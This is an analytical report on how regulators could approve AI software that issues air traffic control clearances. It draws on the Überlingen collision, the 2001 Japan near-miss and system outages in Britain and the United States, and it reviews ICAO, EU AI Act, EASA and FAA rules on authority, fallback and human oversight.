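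European licensing rules require controllers to work a minimum number of hours at their unit and to requalify after a break of more than 90 days. If hours spent watching software count towards that minimum, a supervisor could hold a valid licence for years without issuing a clearance. The approval should count only hours spent directing traffic, live or in a suitable simulator, and require some of them to be live.

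## Settling in advance who prevails in a disagreement and what happens in a failure

Even a well-trained supervisor will sometimes disagree with the software. An aircraft on approach at 140 knots covers its last nautical mile in about 26 seconds, which leaves no time to discuss who is right. The crew should never have to choose between conflicting instructions, so somebody has to set the order of authority before the tower opens.

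A fixed order of authority also lets each party predict what the others will do. When two aircraft meet at the same height, it hardly matters which one climbs as long as the other descends, but they are in danger if each crew follows a different authority. People in aviation learned this from a collision in which a controller and a machine gave opposite instructions.

### The collision over Überlingen

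On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter from Bergamo to Brussels were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A control centre in Zurich, run by the Swiss provider Skyguide, was responsible for both. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed what happened in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

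One of the two controllers on the night shift had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other was covering two workstations, with two radar screens and two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians were changing the airspace sectors in the centre's computers. Their work had put the radar into a fallback mode without the usual visual warning of conflicts, and nothing on the screen showed that the warning was missing. They had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on the backup telephone, which was faulty.

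Both aircraft carried TCAS, an onboard system that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and predicts how close they will come. If the danger is serious, the two TCAS units coordinate so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm at the Karlsruhe control centre warns of the conflict. Staff there telephone Zurich eleven times without getting through. |
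| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both descend. |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend and places the other aircraft on the Tupolev's right. It is on the left. |
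| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on TCAS orders. The controller does not hear them. |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, had twice pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down". Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he turned back to the Airbus.

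Either order would probably have worked if both crews had followed the same authority. Eurocontrol simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both had obeyed TCAS. The Boeing's crew did obey it, as their training required. If they had ignored it and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed below them, because it had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision.

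The rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. International procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control but said pilots were expected to follow it even against a clearance. The Tupolev's operations manual called controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout the most important means of avoiding a collision, yet it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had never practised handling such a conflict in a simulator, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS.

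An order of authority must also specify who may act when the person in charge cannot be reached. The Karlsruhe controllers knew of the danger more than two minutes before the collision and could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency. But the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

### An earlier warning in Japan

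Something very similar had happened seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo towards another of the airline's planes, a DC-10 cruising at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller confused the two and told the 747 to descend. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain obeyed the controller and the DC-10's captain obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended. The trainee's supervisor then stepped in but gave an instruction to flight 957, which was not in the airspace, according to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*.

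The 747's captain did not climb because he feared the aircraft lacked the thrust and might stall. He finally put it into a steep dive, and the two aircraft missed each other by 105 to 165 metres horizontally and 20 to 60 metres vertically, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The 747 had 427 people aboard and the DC-10 had 250. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission counted 100 injured, all on the 747.

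The ground system failed to warn the controllers because it could not allow for turning aircraft, as Fullbrook (2002) reported in Flight International. In June 2001 the investigators' interim report blamed manoeuvres that contradicted TCAS and recommended a study of how pilots respond to it, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). Japan Airlines changed its procedures to put TCAS first, but an airline cannot bind the crew of the other aircraft. The international rules had not changed when the Tupolev and the Boeing collided a year later.

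The Japanese commission published its final report eleven days after the German collision and asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to make clear that pilots should follow TCAS. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October. The organisation amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*.

The courts in the two countries blamed different people. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. It gave three of them suspended prison sentences, fined the fourth, and acquitted four other employees. The controller never stood trial because a man whose wife and two children died in the collision killed him in 2004. Japanese courts convicted the trainee and the supervisor, and the Supreme Court upheld their suspended sentences in 2010. The Swiss verdict came closer to the organisational cause the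 BFU had found, which was that managers let one person do a job meant for two.

### How narrow the machine's priority is

The TCAS rule is too narrow to prove that machines should outrank controllers. TCAS takes over only when a collision is close, about 35 seconds away at high altitude, and it can order only a climb, a descent or a change in vertical speed. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. A pilot may disregard an order that would endanger the aircraft, and the Tupolev's manual gave the separate system that warns of approaching ground priority over TCAS.

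The TCAS rule also settles who is responsible for separating an aircraft at each moment. The controller stops being responsible once the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow TCAS, and must not try to change its path after the crew report the manoeuvre. When TCAS announces that the conflict is over, the crew return to their clearance and tell the controller, who becomes responsible again after acknowledging the report.

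TCAS has priority over the controller mainly because it has information the controller lacks about what the other crew are being told to do. That reason doesn't apply to software that chooses takeoff clearances. Such software does not coordinate with a second unit in the other cockpit, so giving it priority over a supervisor has to be justified by its own record.

TCAS also gives almost no help near the runway, where a tower needs it most. According to the Tupolev's manual, it stops ordering climbs and descents when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet. On a normal approach, that is a little under three nautical miles from the runway, or the last 73 seconds of the flight. TCAS cannot detect a van on the runway either, because the van has no transponder. An automated tower therefore needs its own rule for runway conflicts.

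The software also has to obey the existing rule, because crews will follow TCAS over its instructions just as they would over a controller's. It must recognise a crew's report of a TCAS order and stop giving that aircraft instructions. At Überlingen the report was lost, partly because both pilots spoke at once and partly because the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. The BFU recommended sending TCAS orders to the ground automatically, and an approver should be reluctant to accept a tower whose software relies on crews reporting them by radio.

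### Choosing a rule for the tower

Letting the supervisor always prevail is the simplest rule, and it keeps a person in charge. It works badly when the supervisor has less information than the software. Suppose two airliners with similar callsigns are approaching in fog. The software detects a van on the runway and instructs the nearer airliner to go around. The supervisor confuses the two callsigns, as the Japanese trainee did, and tells the nearer crew to continue. Under this rule, the crew follows the supervisor's instruction and lands on the van.

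Giving the software priority in the last seconds would prevent that accident, but it could cause another. Suppose an airliner with a fire in the cabin is one mile from landing. The supervisor has sent fire engines to wait beside the runway, and one has stopped with its nose over the holding line. The software detects a vehicle in the protected area, orders a go-around and blocks the supervisor's correction. The crew may refuse the order in an emergency, but they have less than half a minute to work out why the tower gave it.

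A third possible rule is to follow the more cautious instruction. This suits permissions not yet given, such as a takeoff clearance. Once aircraft are moving, it may be unclear which instruction is more cautious. If an airliner is halfway across the runway with another about to land, telling it to stop leaves it in the way, even though "stop" sounds safer than "keep going". At Überlingen both orders were meant to avoid a collision, so comparing their caution would not have settled which to follow.

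An approver could set different rules for different moments. Before a clearance reaches the crew, either the supervisor or the software could withhold it. After that, the supervisor could prevail, with one listed exception. If an arriving aircraft is less than a minute from landing and an independent sensor shows the runway occupied, the automatic go-around order would stand. A slow supervisor needs about a minute to understand a conflict and turn the aircraft away.

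The burning airliner needs an exception to that exception. The supervisor could switch off the automatic order for a particular flight as soon as its crew declared an emergency, while there was still time to think. The system would record who did so and when, and from then on the supervisor would be responsible for checking that the runway was clear. The approver should also check whether an automatic go-around could send an aircraft into one that has just taken off. If it could, the tower needs wider gaps between arrivals and departures before anyone gives the order priority.

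Whatever the rule, the crew should hear only one voice at a time, because the supervisor and the software may block each other if they transmit on the same frequency at once. The radio could cut off the software whenever the supervisor starts to speak, except during a protected go-around order. No tower seems to have tried this division of authority, so the provider would have to test it in a simulator, with crews who do not know which instruction is coming.

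### When stopping is not an option

Rules about disagreement assume that both the software and the supervisor are working. If the software stops, the tower needs a fallback plan for what the system and staff do next. This problem is easier for driverless metros, because trains can brake to a stop and wait when the signalling fails. Stopping is a good default for most metro failures, although a burning train should reach a station first if it can.

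When a control tower's software fails, taking over from it could easily be harder for the supervisor than detecting its errors or working with it to do better than either could alone. The supervisor has to take over at once, with whatever traffic the software had accepted. The tower can hold aircraft on the ground, but those in the air have to land somewhere before they run short of fuel. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by contrast, ranks taking over from a failed system as the least demanding of these three kinds of human oversight.

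In an illustrative case, an automated tower handles 20 arrivals and 20 departures an hour, evenly spaced. Every arriving flight lasts 90 minutes, so 30 aircraft are on their way at any time. The software fails, and flights to and from the airport immediately stop taking off. The supervisor, working alone, can land one aircraft every five minutes. If a second controller arrives after half an hour, the two can land one every three minutes. Each aircraft has enough fuel to wait 20 minutes before it must divert to another airport.

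| | Supervisor alone | Second controller after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landed in the first 90 minutes | 18 | 26 |
| Aircraft still waiting at 90 minutes | 12 | 4 |
| Longest wait if nobody diverts | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Aircraft that must divert | 8 | None |

Having a second controller half an hour away therefore means a delay instead of eight diversions. If diverted, those eight aircraft also need an airport that can take them. If the neighbouring towers use the same software and it has failed there too, a plan that looked sound for one airport will not work for the region.

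An approver can use the same arithmetic to set a traffic limit. Let *m* be the number of aircraft an hour that staff can land by hand, *T* the flight time, *W* the longest acceptable wait, and *a* the number of arrivals an hour. When the last airborne aircraft arrives, (*a* − *m*) × *T* aircraft are waiting, and the last one has to wait (*a* − *m*) × *T*/*m*. No aircraft has to divert if *a* is no more than *m* × (1 + *W*/*T*). With one supervisor, the limit is 12 × (1 + 20/90), or about 14 arrivals an hour instead of 20. For three-hour flights, it falls to about 13. An airport that receives long flights can therefore schedule only slightly more arrivals than its staff could land by hand.

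The calculation leaves out the first minute, which is the most dangerous. When the software fails, one aircraft may be seconds from landing while another taxis towards the runway, so the last clearances the software gave must already ensure separation. A separate transmitter could also broadcast a recorded message telling aircraft on the ground to hold position. The provider would have to word it carefully, because an aircraft already crossing the runway should not stop there.

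### Britain, August 2023

On 28 August 2023, the program that processes flight plans for British controllers received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included a navigation point in North Dakota with the code DVL, which Deauville in France also uses. The program confused the two and calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it. It then shut down, as designed, to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down as well. The sequence took about 20 seconds, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

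The program was conventional software, and the review does not attribute the failure to AI. It had processed more than 15 million plans before this combination of circumstances arose. NATS had specified that the program must handle duplicate codes, but the manufacturer overlooked the necessary logic when programming it, and neither company's tests caught the omission.

Staff could enter about 60 flight plans by hand an hour, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy period. NATS and Eurocontrol therefore limited British airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. They could not restrict aircraft already in the air, so staff concentrated on updating the plans for those flights. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. But the fallback served its main purpose, since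 nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure.

Shutting down was reasonable in that case because the controllers' system already held four hours of flight data. A tower program that shut itself down whenever it received an impossible input would leave aircraft without instructions within seconds. It would need to pass the doubtful flight to a person and carry on with the others.

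The backup had its own power supply and room but ran the same software as the main system, so it protected the service only against broken equipment. NATS does use different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, and accepts the cost. Software that issues runway clearances surely belongs in that group. An approver can check whether the backup fails in the same way by giving it the input that crashed the main system.

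Staffing and management slowed the recovery more than software did. The engineer who could perform a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not seek the manufacturer's help for more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. NATS made decisions jointly, with no single person accountable for managing the incident. At Zurich, three extra colleagues had been in the control room, one of them to support the controller, but the controller did not know what their tasks were. An automated tower should have one named person on each shift who can declare a failure and stop departures without asking anyone first.

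NATS estimated that restoring 80% of its processing capacity by hand would need about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The reviewers accepted that this was not justified. They were probably right on cost alone, since the incident cost about as much as employing the extra staff for seven to nine years. The same comparison doesn't work for a tower, because its spare controllers would be there to land aircraft as well as to prevent delays.

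### The United States, November 2026

On 13 November 2026, a flood of data destabilised the network that carries radar and radio signals for American controllers, disrupting 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route centres. The FAA stopped departures across the country at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and resumed them at 8:15 p.m., according to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely.

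The excess network traffic came from two sites, and at one of them the FAA's network contractor had been installing a new router. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). The FAA was still looking for the root cause in mid-November, but attributed the instability to its old network and said its SMART planning tool was not involved. The work at Zurich in 2002 was also an upgrade. A provider should therefore reduce air traffic and add staff before such work begins, and tell controllers exactly which warnings they will lose.

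The 3,500 landings are encouraging evidence for the American fallback, but much weaker evidence for a fallback at an automated tower. Some radar and radio channels kept working, and the controllers using them were well practised and already directing the traffic. At an automated tower with a distant supervisor, one network failure could cut off the software's data, the supervisor's cameras and the radio together. Controllers in conventional towers have a signal lamp for aircraft they cannot reach by radio, with steady green to clear a landing and steady red to refuse it, but somebody has to be in the tower to point the lamp.

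## Approving the automated system

Many requirements in aviation law depend on having a person in the tower, such as the requirement for a signal lamp, which somebody has to point. A provider that wants software to issue clearances therefore needs a certificate for the software, permission to change how the tower works, suitable licences for its supervisors and, for some functions, changes to the law.

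### Rules written for a person

Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), contains the international standards for air traffic services. It assigns most of the work to a "unit", which must work out where aircraft are relative to one another and issue clearances that prevent collisions. Software could do both without violating that wording. But Annex 11 also requires the controller to listen to a pilot's readback and correct any mistake immediately, and Annex 1, on licensing, requires controllers to be at least 21 and medically fit.

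Doc 4444, ICAO's manual of detailed procedures, requires aerodrome controllers to keep a continuous watch on the airport by visual observation. ICAO later amended it so that regulators could approve cameras in place of windows. That was enough for remote towers, because controllers stayed in charge of the runway and only the way they saw it changed. An automated tower would need an amendment covering who or what keeps the watch.

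| Rule | What it requires of people | What an automated tower would need |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 11 | The controller checks readbacks | A rule on how software may check them |
| ICAO Doc 4444 | Aerodrome controllers keep a continuous watch | Permission for sensors and software to keep it |
| EU Regulation 2015/340 | Controllers hold a licence that covers their type of work and their unit | A licence designed for supervisors |
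| EU Regulation 2017/373 | Providers manage controllers' fatigue, stress and rosters | Similar rules for supervisors, including for boredom |
| US Part 65 | Nobody may act as a tower controller without the right credentials | A decision on whether software may act as one |

An approver should reject any argument from a supplier's lawyer that software needs no credentials because the American rule restricts only people. The drafters did not consider software that issues clearances, so the gap in their wording is no evidence that anyone judged such software safe.

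A country could open an automated tower before ICAO rewrites these texts or other countries agree on how to regulate it, because states may depart from an annex standard if they notify ICAO of the difference. Foreign crews would arrive expecting a human controller, so the state would have to tell them what the software could and could not process. Annex 11 also requires a safety assessment, and consultation with airspace users, before any significant safety-related change to air traffic control.

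### Certifying the equipment and approving the change

Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation, requires controllers to hold licences and air navigation service providers to hold certificates. The regulation would require an automated tower to have two approvals, each from a different authority.

One approval covers the equipment. Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA certifies the design of equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots or helps air traffic control keep aircraft apart. For surveillance equipment and some other types, an approved manufacturer can instead declare that its own design complies. Software that issues runway clearances would surely need EASA's certificate. The cameras feeding it might need only a declaration, which may be reasonable while a controller is watching the pictures. But if the software relies on those cameras alone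 to decide that a runway is empty, the approver should examine them as closely as the software.

The other approval is for the change at the airport. Regulation 2017/373 treats a tower's people, procedures and equipment together as one "functional system". The provider assesses the hazards of a planned change and notifies the competent authority, usually a national one. The authority decides whether to review the safety argument based on how complex or unfamiliar the argument is likely to be and how serious the consequences could be. If it does, the provider cannot put the change into service until the authority approves it.

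A provider could automate a tower without the review it clearly deserves by making twenty modest software updates that each look familiar after the one before. The authority can prevent this by deciding in advance to review every change in who chooses a clearance or in whether a person must confirm it.

A tower certified by EASA may still be unsafe at a particular airport. The design might work well in the conditions its manufacturer declared, but those might not include the airport's flying school, badly placed runway crossing or fog from a nearby river. In its terms of reference for new AI rules, EASA lists the regulations on controller licensing, providers and equipment among those it intends to amend, so it evidently expects the existing texts to be insufficient.

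Britain kept its own versions of Regulations 2018/1139, 2017/373 and 2015/340 when it left the EU, so the Civil Aviation Authority reviews changes in much the same way and controllers need similar licences. Regulation 2023/1768 came later and does not apply in Britain, so a British provider would have to prove the equipment's safety mainly through its own safety case. One authority would then see the evidence about both the software and the airport, but the provider can only present what its supplier is willing to disclose. The Authority published a strategy for regulating AI in 2024 but seems to have no binding specifications for AI that controls aircraft.

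### How the EU AI Act reaches a tower

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements apply directly to companies that sell medical devices containing such systems, but not to companies that sell tower software, because the Act leaves most of aviation to aviation law.

Article 108 amends Regulation 2018/1139 so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed aviation rules about AI safety components. The requirements therefore apply to a tower only once the Commission has written them into aviation rules, which aviation authorities then enforce with their existing powers. Because the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, it doesn't have to copy them word for word.

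Article 108 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required future rules on air traffic providers and their equipment to take account of the Act's requirements, but it omitted rules on controllers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this duty to seven more articles of Regulation 2018/1139, including those on controllers and their training organisations. The Parliament and Council called this a technical correction, but it matters more than that suggests for an automated tower, because a future licence for supervisors will have to take account of the Act's requirement for human oversight.

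The omnibus also postponed the obligations for high-risk AI, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as education and employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 108, however, applies from the day the omnibus took effect, which the law firm Cooley (2026) gives as 27 July 2026, six days earlier than planned. The earlier date makes little practical difference, because the Commission has no deadline for writing the aviation rules. Under the omnibus, such rules are expected to incorporate the requirements only "in due course".

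A supplier probably could not rely on Article 60a to test an automated tower. The omnibus added the article so that countries could allow tests of high-risk AI in real-world conditions, but it covers products under a list of laws in the Act's Annex I, and the aviation entry concerns only unmanned aircraft and their equipment. A live trial would still need approval as a change under Regulation 2017/373.

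### What Article 14 would require

Article 14 requires designers to build high-risk AI so that "natural persons" can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight must suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

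Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems. This is hard to achieve in a tower, because a supervisor may have the power to override the software but not the time. If the Commission copies Article 14 into aviation rules without specifying how much time a supervisor must have, a provider could satisfy the wording with a supervisor who would rarely be able to intervene in time.

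Article 14 also requires a way to halt the system in a safe state, such as a stop button. For a tower, that state has to be safe for aircraft already in the air, so an approver should ask the provider to demonstrate the stop button in a simulation of the busiest hour the approval would allow.

Article 14 is hardest to reconcile with Level 3B. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft of Issue 03 proposes to satisfy the article with either a remote person who responds to alerts or an independent monitoring system. But a monitoring system is not a natural person, however well it works. The Commission only has to take Article 14 into account, so it has some room to depart from it. It would be more honest to announce a departure and defend it with safety evidence than to describe one machine monitoring another as human oversight.

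### EASA's proposed specifications

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened them to public comment for three months. The draft sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA hopes will also allow the use of AI in parts of aviation that Article 108 does not cover. But the specifications cover only Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal was planned for 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

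The second proposal is meant to fit the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation, so air traffic providers need it before they can rely on the first. EASA did not include it in the list of recent work it gave regulators in September 2026. Once both are final, they could cover a tool that tells controllers when a runway is clear, or software that issues route clearances while a controller checks each one, but they will not cover a tower in which software has full authority.

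For machine learning, EASA wants evidence about the data as well as the finished program, because the data largely determine how the program behaves. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, then shows that the data cover them, trains the model, and tests whether it performs well on cases that were not in the training data. Engineers must then show that the version installed in the tower still behaves like the one they trained.

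The envelope is hard to cover because some combinations of conditions are rare. The small airport imagined earlier has about 36,500 takeoffs and landings a year. Suppose 2% happen in fog, 25% at night, and 1% with a vehicle close to the runway. If these conditions are independent, all three occur together about twice a year. A data set could match the airport's traffic perfectly and still contain almost no examples of the case that most worries the approver. The developer would have to add simulated examples or examples from other airports and explain why they are realistic, or else exclude that case from the envelope.

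EASA also makes the amount of evidence depend on how much people rely on a tool. If someone fully and independently checks everything a tool produces, the tool may not need formal qualification. This is sensible for software that helps engineers prepare documents, but in a tower it gives suppliers a reason to exaggerate how thoroughly the controller checks. The agency acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An approver should therefore ask for measurements of what controllers actually do when the software proposes a clearance.

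### The draft for Level 3

Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper is the first to address Level 3 in detail. It also extends the guidance to software that learns by trial and error and software that reasons from recorded knowledge, such as an expert system. EASA called it the last concept paper under its current AI roadmap. A concept paper has no legal force, so completing Issue 03 would not by itself permit an automated tower.

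*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft would require every applicant to say what the AI does and assess its safety, security and ethics. EASA would set the amount of further evidence according to the AI level and the software assurance level, which reflects how much harm a failure could cause. Takeoff clearances would be near the top of both scales. The applicant would also have to explain the software both to supervisors, who need the right information in time to act on it, and to engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need a much deeper account of how it reached its result.

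Normal certification is based on the effects of equipment failure, with no credit for accidents the equipment prevents. Under one proposal in the draft, an EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step if an applicant showed that its AI made operations safer overall. A short-staffed provider would find this attractive, since it could argue that software is safer than an exhausted controller. But the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. It might apply to software that warns of taxiway conflicts, but it should not reduce the evidence required for software that clears aircraft onto a runway.

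The draft would also let applicants gather experience through shadow running. This could supply local data before approval, but it cannot show how pilots would respond to the software's instructions.

A regulator can sometimes approve a new system before the rules for it are finished. In its *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA said it was already applying its earlier concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project where the general rules do not fit. The first automated tower would probably need something similar. Special conditions can be tailored closely to a project, but they depend heavily on negotiation between the regulator and the applicant, so the regulator should publish its reasons and let controllers and pilots comment before it decides.

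EASA's progress at lower levels suggests how far off this is. In October 2024 its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). The air traffic examples in Issue 02 are also modest, and include one system that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend and another that helps controllers space arrivals. For Level 3B, Soudain expected applicants to need "extremely powerful safety and security analyses" (Aviation Week, *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*).

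### What pilots and industry answered

The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, objected to NPA 2025-07 and insisted that humans remain the sole decision-makers, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Taken literally, this position would rule out much of Level 2 and all of Level 3. It would allow a tower to use a system as narrow as TCAS if a person still made the final decision, but not software that issued clearances by itself.

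Companies worried more about cost. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reported warnings that compliance could require significant investment, slow development and weaken the industry's competitive position. That is a fair concern for a small supplier of a low-risk tool, but it is much less persuasive for runway clearances, where a software error could put two aircraft on the same runway. A supplier is not ready to sell software for this use if it cannot afford to show what its data cover.

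Controllers' organisations do not seem to have published a detailed response to the proposal, but one might repeat IFATCA's objection to turning controllers into monitors. The closest evidence of wider professional opinion is a survey that EASA (2025) released two months before the proposal. Aviation professionals rated eight imagined uses of AI, and their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. About two-thirds rejected at least one use. Their concerns included accountability and the loss of human skill, and a large majority wanted robust regulation. The survey does not show how many would accept an automated tower, but it suggests that professionals judge each use separately, which supports approving functions one at a time.

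EASA has since tried to turn some of these concerns into requirements. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides for regulators in Asia, lists the risk of de-skilling and gaps in staff competence among the subjects of EASA's ethics assessment. A promise of training would be weak evidence that a tower had dealt with either problem. The provider could instead show how many supervisors could still direct the airport's normal traffic by hand after two years of watching software do it.

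### When the regulator also runs the towers

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience. It also advises treating AI as a tool and not describing it as though it were a person. It distinguishes AI that engineers have trained and then fixed from AI that keeps learning in service. This distinction would help someone approving an automated tower, who could approve one fixed version and treat each retraining as a new change. But the roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and does not explain how to approve software that issues clearances.

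The FAA also has a conflict of interest that most other regulators avoid. Its Air Traffic Organization runs the towers and would buy the software. A separate FAA office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, oversees it and must approve certain safety decisions, such as changes to separation minimums. Both answer to the FAA administrator, who also has to deal with staff shortages, delays and politicians who have promised modern equipment.

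The collision near Reagan Washington National Airport shows how an agency can fail to act on its own information. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent investigator, found that a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times there between October 2021 and December 2024. The FAA had the data but did not move the helicopter route. An outside regulator with the same data might have acted sooner, although the record alone isn't enough to prove it.

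Many countries separate the provision of air traffic services from their regulation. In 1996, Canada transferred its air traffic services to Nav Canada, a private non-profit company regulated by Transport Canada. Britain separated NATS from the Civil Aviation Authority in 2001. German controllers work for a state-owned company supervised by a federal office. EU law requires supervisory authorities to be independent of the providers they oversee, at least in how they function.

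Separating the regulator from the operator makes it easier to refuse an application or criticise a failure. When NATS's flight-planning system failed in 2023, the Civil Aviation Authority could commission a public review of a company it did not run. But independence is not enough on its own. Skyguide had an outside regulator in 2002, but its managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night.

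A separate regulator may also know less than the provider about how the software works. EASA advises authorities to decide early which evidence they can review themselves and which needs an independent assessor. Few people understand both machine learning and air traffic control, and suppliers can usually pay them more than a regulator can. If the authority needs the supplier to explain the supplier's own evidence, the two are only formally separate. Sharing a team of specialists among several national authorities would help, as would charging applicants a fee to pay for assessors the authority chooses.

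The United States could reduce the conflict without reorganising the FAA. The oversight office could publish its reasons for approving an automated tower, and an outside panel with full access to the test results could comment before the tower opened. Congress could also require the office's written consent, so that an administrator who wanted to overrule it would have to do so publicly.

### Drone traffic services as a precedent

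Drone traffic services already use software to prevent conflicts without a controller choosing each flight path. In Europe, Regulation 2021/664 has applied since January 2023 to U-space, which is airspace where drones must use certain digital services. Before each flight, a certified company checks the planned route and time against those it has already authorised. If the new plan conflicts with an authorised flight, the company does not permit the drone to take off as planned. EASA certified its first U-space service provider, ANRA Technologies, in 2025.

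The service has been slow to spread. Drone companies described the obstacles in their *White Paper on a Strategy for Enabling 'Specific' Category BVLOS UAS Operations* (2025), which covers flights beyond the operator's sight. Many crewed aircraft do not transmit their position electronically, so software cannot reliably detect them. The companies proposed several ways to address this, in phases running to the first half of 2029, and focused on airspace up to 1,000 feet above the ground.

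In the United States, the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline in 2024 to make deliveries in the same airspace near Dallas, using software that shares flight plans to keep their drones apart. In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, and Part 146, a companion rule to certify the companies that provide traffic services. Under the proposal, drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but not always to other crewed aircraft, and pilots' groups objected. An approver should check which of these provisions became binding before relying on them as a precedent.

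The drone rules show that a regulator can certify an organisation to manage conflicts without requiring a licensed person to approve every decision. They also show the value of a standard flight-plan format, which a tower could use for route clearances. However, very little of the safety evidence applies to runways, because drone services resolve most conflicts before takeoff, when refusing a flight only delays a parcel. A tower can also refuse a takeoff, but it must handle an airliner that is six miles out and low on fuel.

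A delivery drone has no passengers, and many types can hover or land in a safe place if they lose contact. Drones also exchange data in a fixed format, whereas a tower has to understand speech, sometimes from a frightened student pilot over a poor radio signal. Where U-space overlaps with controlled airspace, controllers still separate drones from crewed aircraft by closing part of the U-space when an aircraft needs to pass. Even the most developed rules for automated conflict management leave a controller in charge near an airport.

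### Approval in stages

A regulator could approve a complete automated tower after a single examination, or approve its functions one at a time. A single examination covers how all the parts work together, and it prevents a provider from using each small approval to make the next one seem inevitable. But the regulator then has to rely mostly on evidence from before the tower opens, when nobody has seen real crews respond to the software.

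European plans favour gradual change. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from the partnership that develops Europe's air traffic systems, describes increasing levels of automation as future capabilities. It forecasts that simple tasks will reach high levels of automation without AI, while more complex ones will need it. A tower would probably automate route clearances at the gate first, then pushback.

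Success at one stage is limited evidence that the software is ready for the next. Suppose it issues 50 pushback clearances a day for two years without a serious error. By the 3/*p* rule, the approver can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about one in 12,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take more than 16 years at that airport. None of those 36,500 clearances required the software to predict whether an aircraft would leave the runway in time for the next one to land. The pushback stage can show that the data links work and that staff report problems, but takeoff clearances need their own evidence.

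The regulator must also be able to refuse to extend a stage. At Leesburg, near Washington, a remote tower handled real traffic for years under an FAA trial, and in 2021 the agency judged it operationally viable. Its design still needed approval, and the tower closed in 2023 after Saab, its supplier, stopped pursuing that approval. The airport kept operating because controllers moved to a mobile tower. The outcome may have frustrated the supplier, passengers and local politicians, but the trial had not forced the FAA to accept the design.

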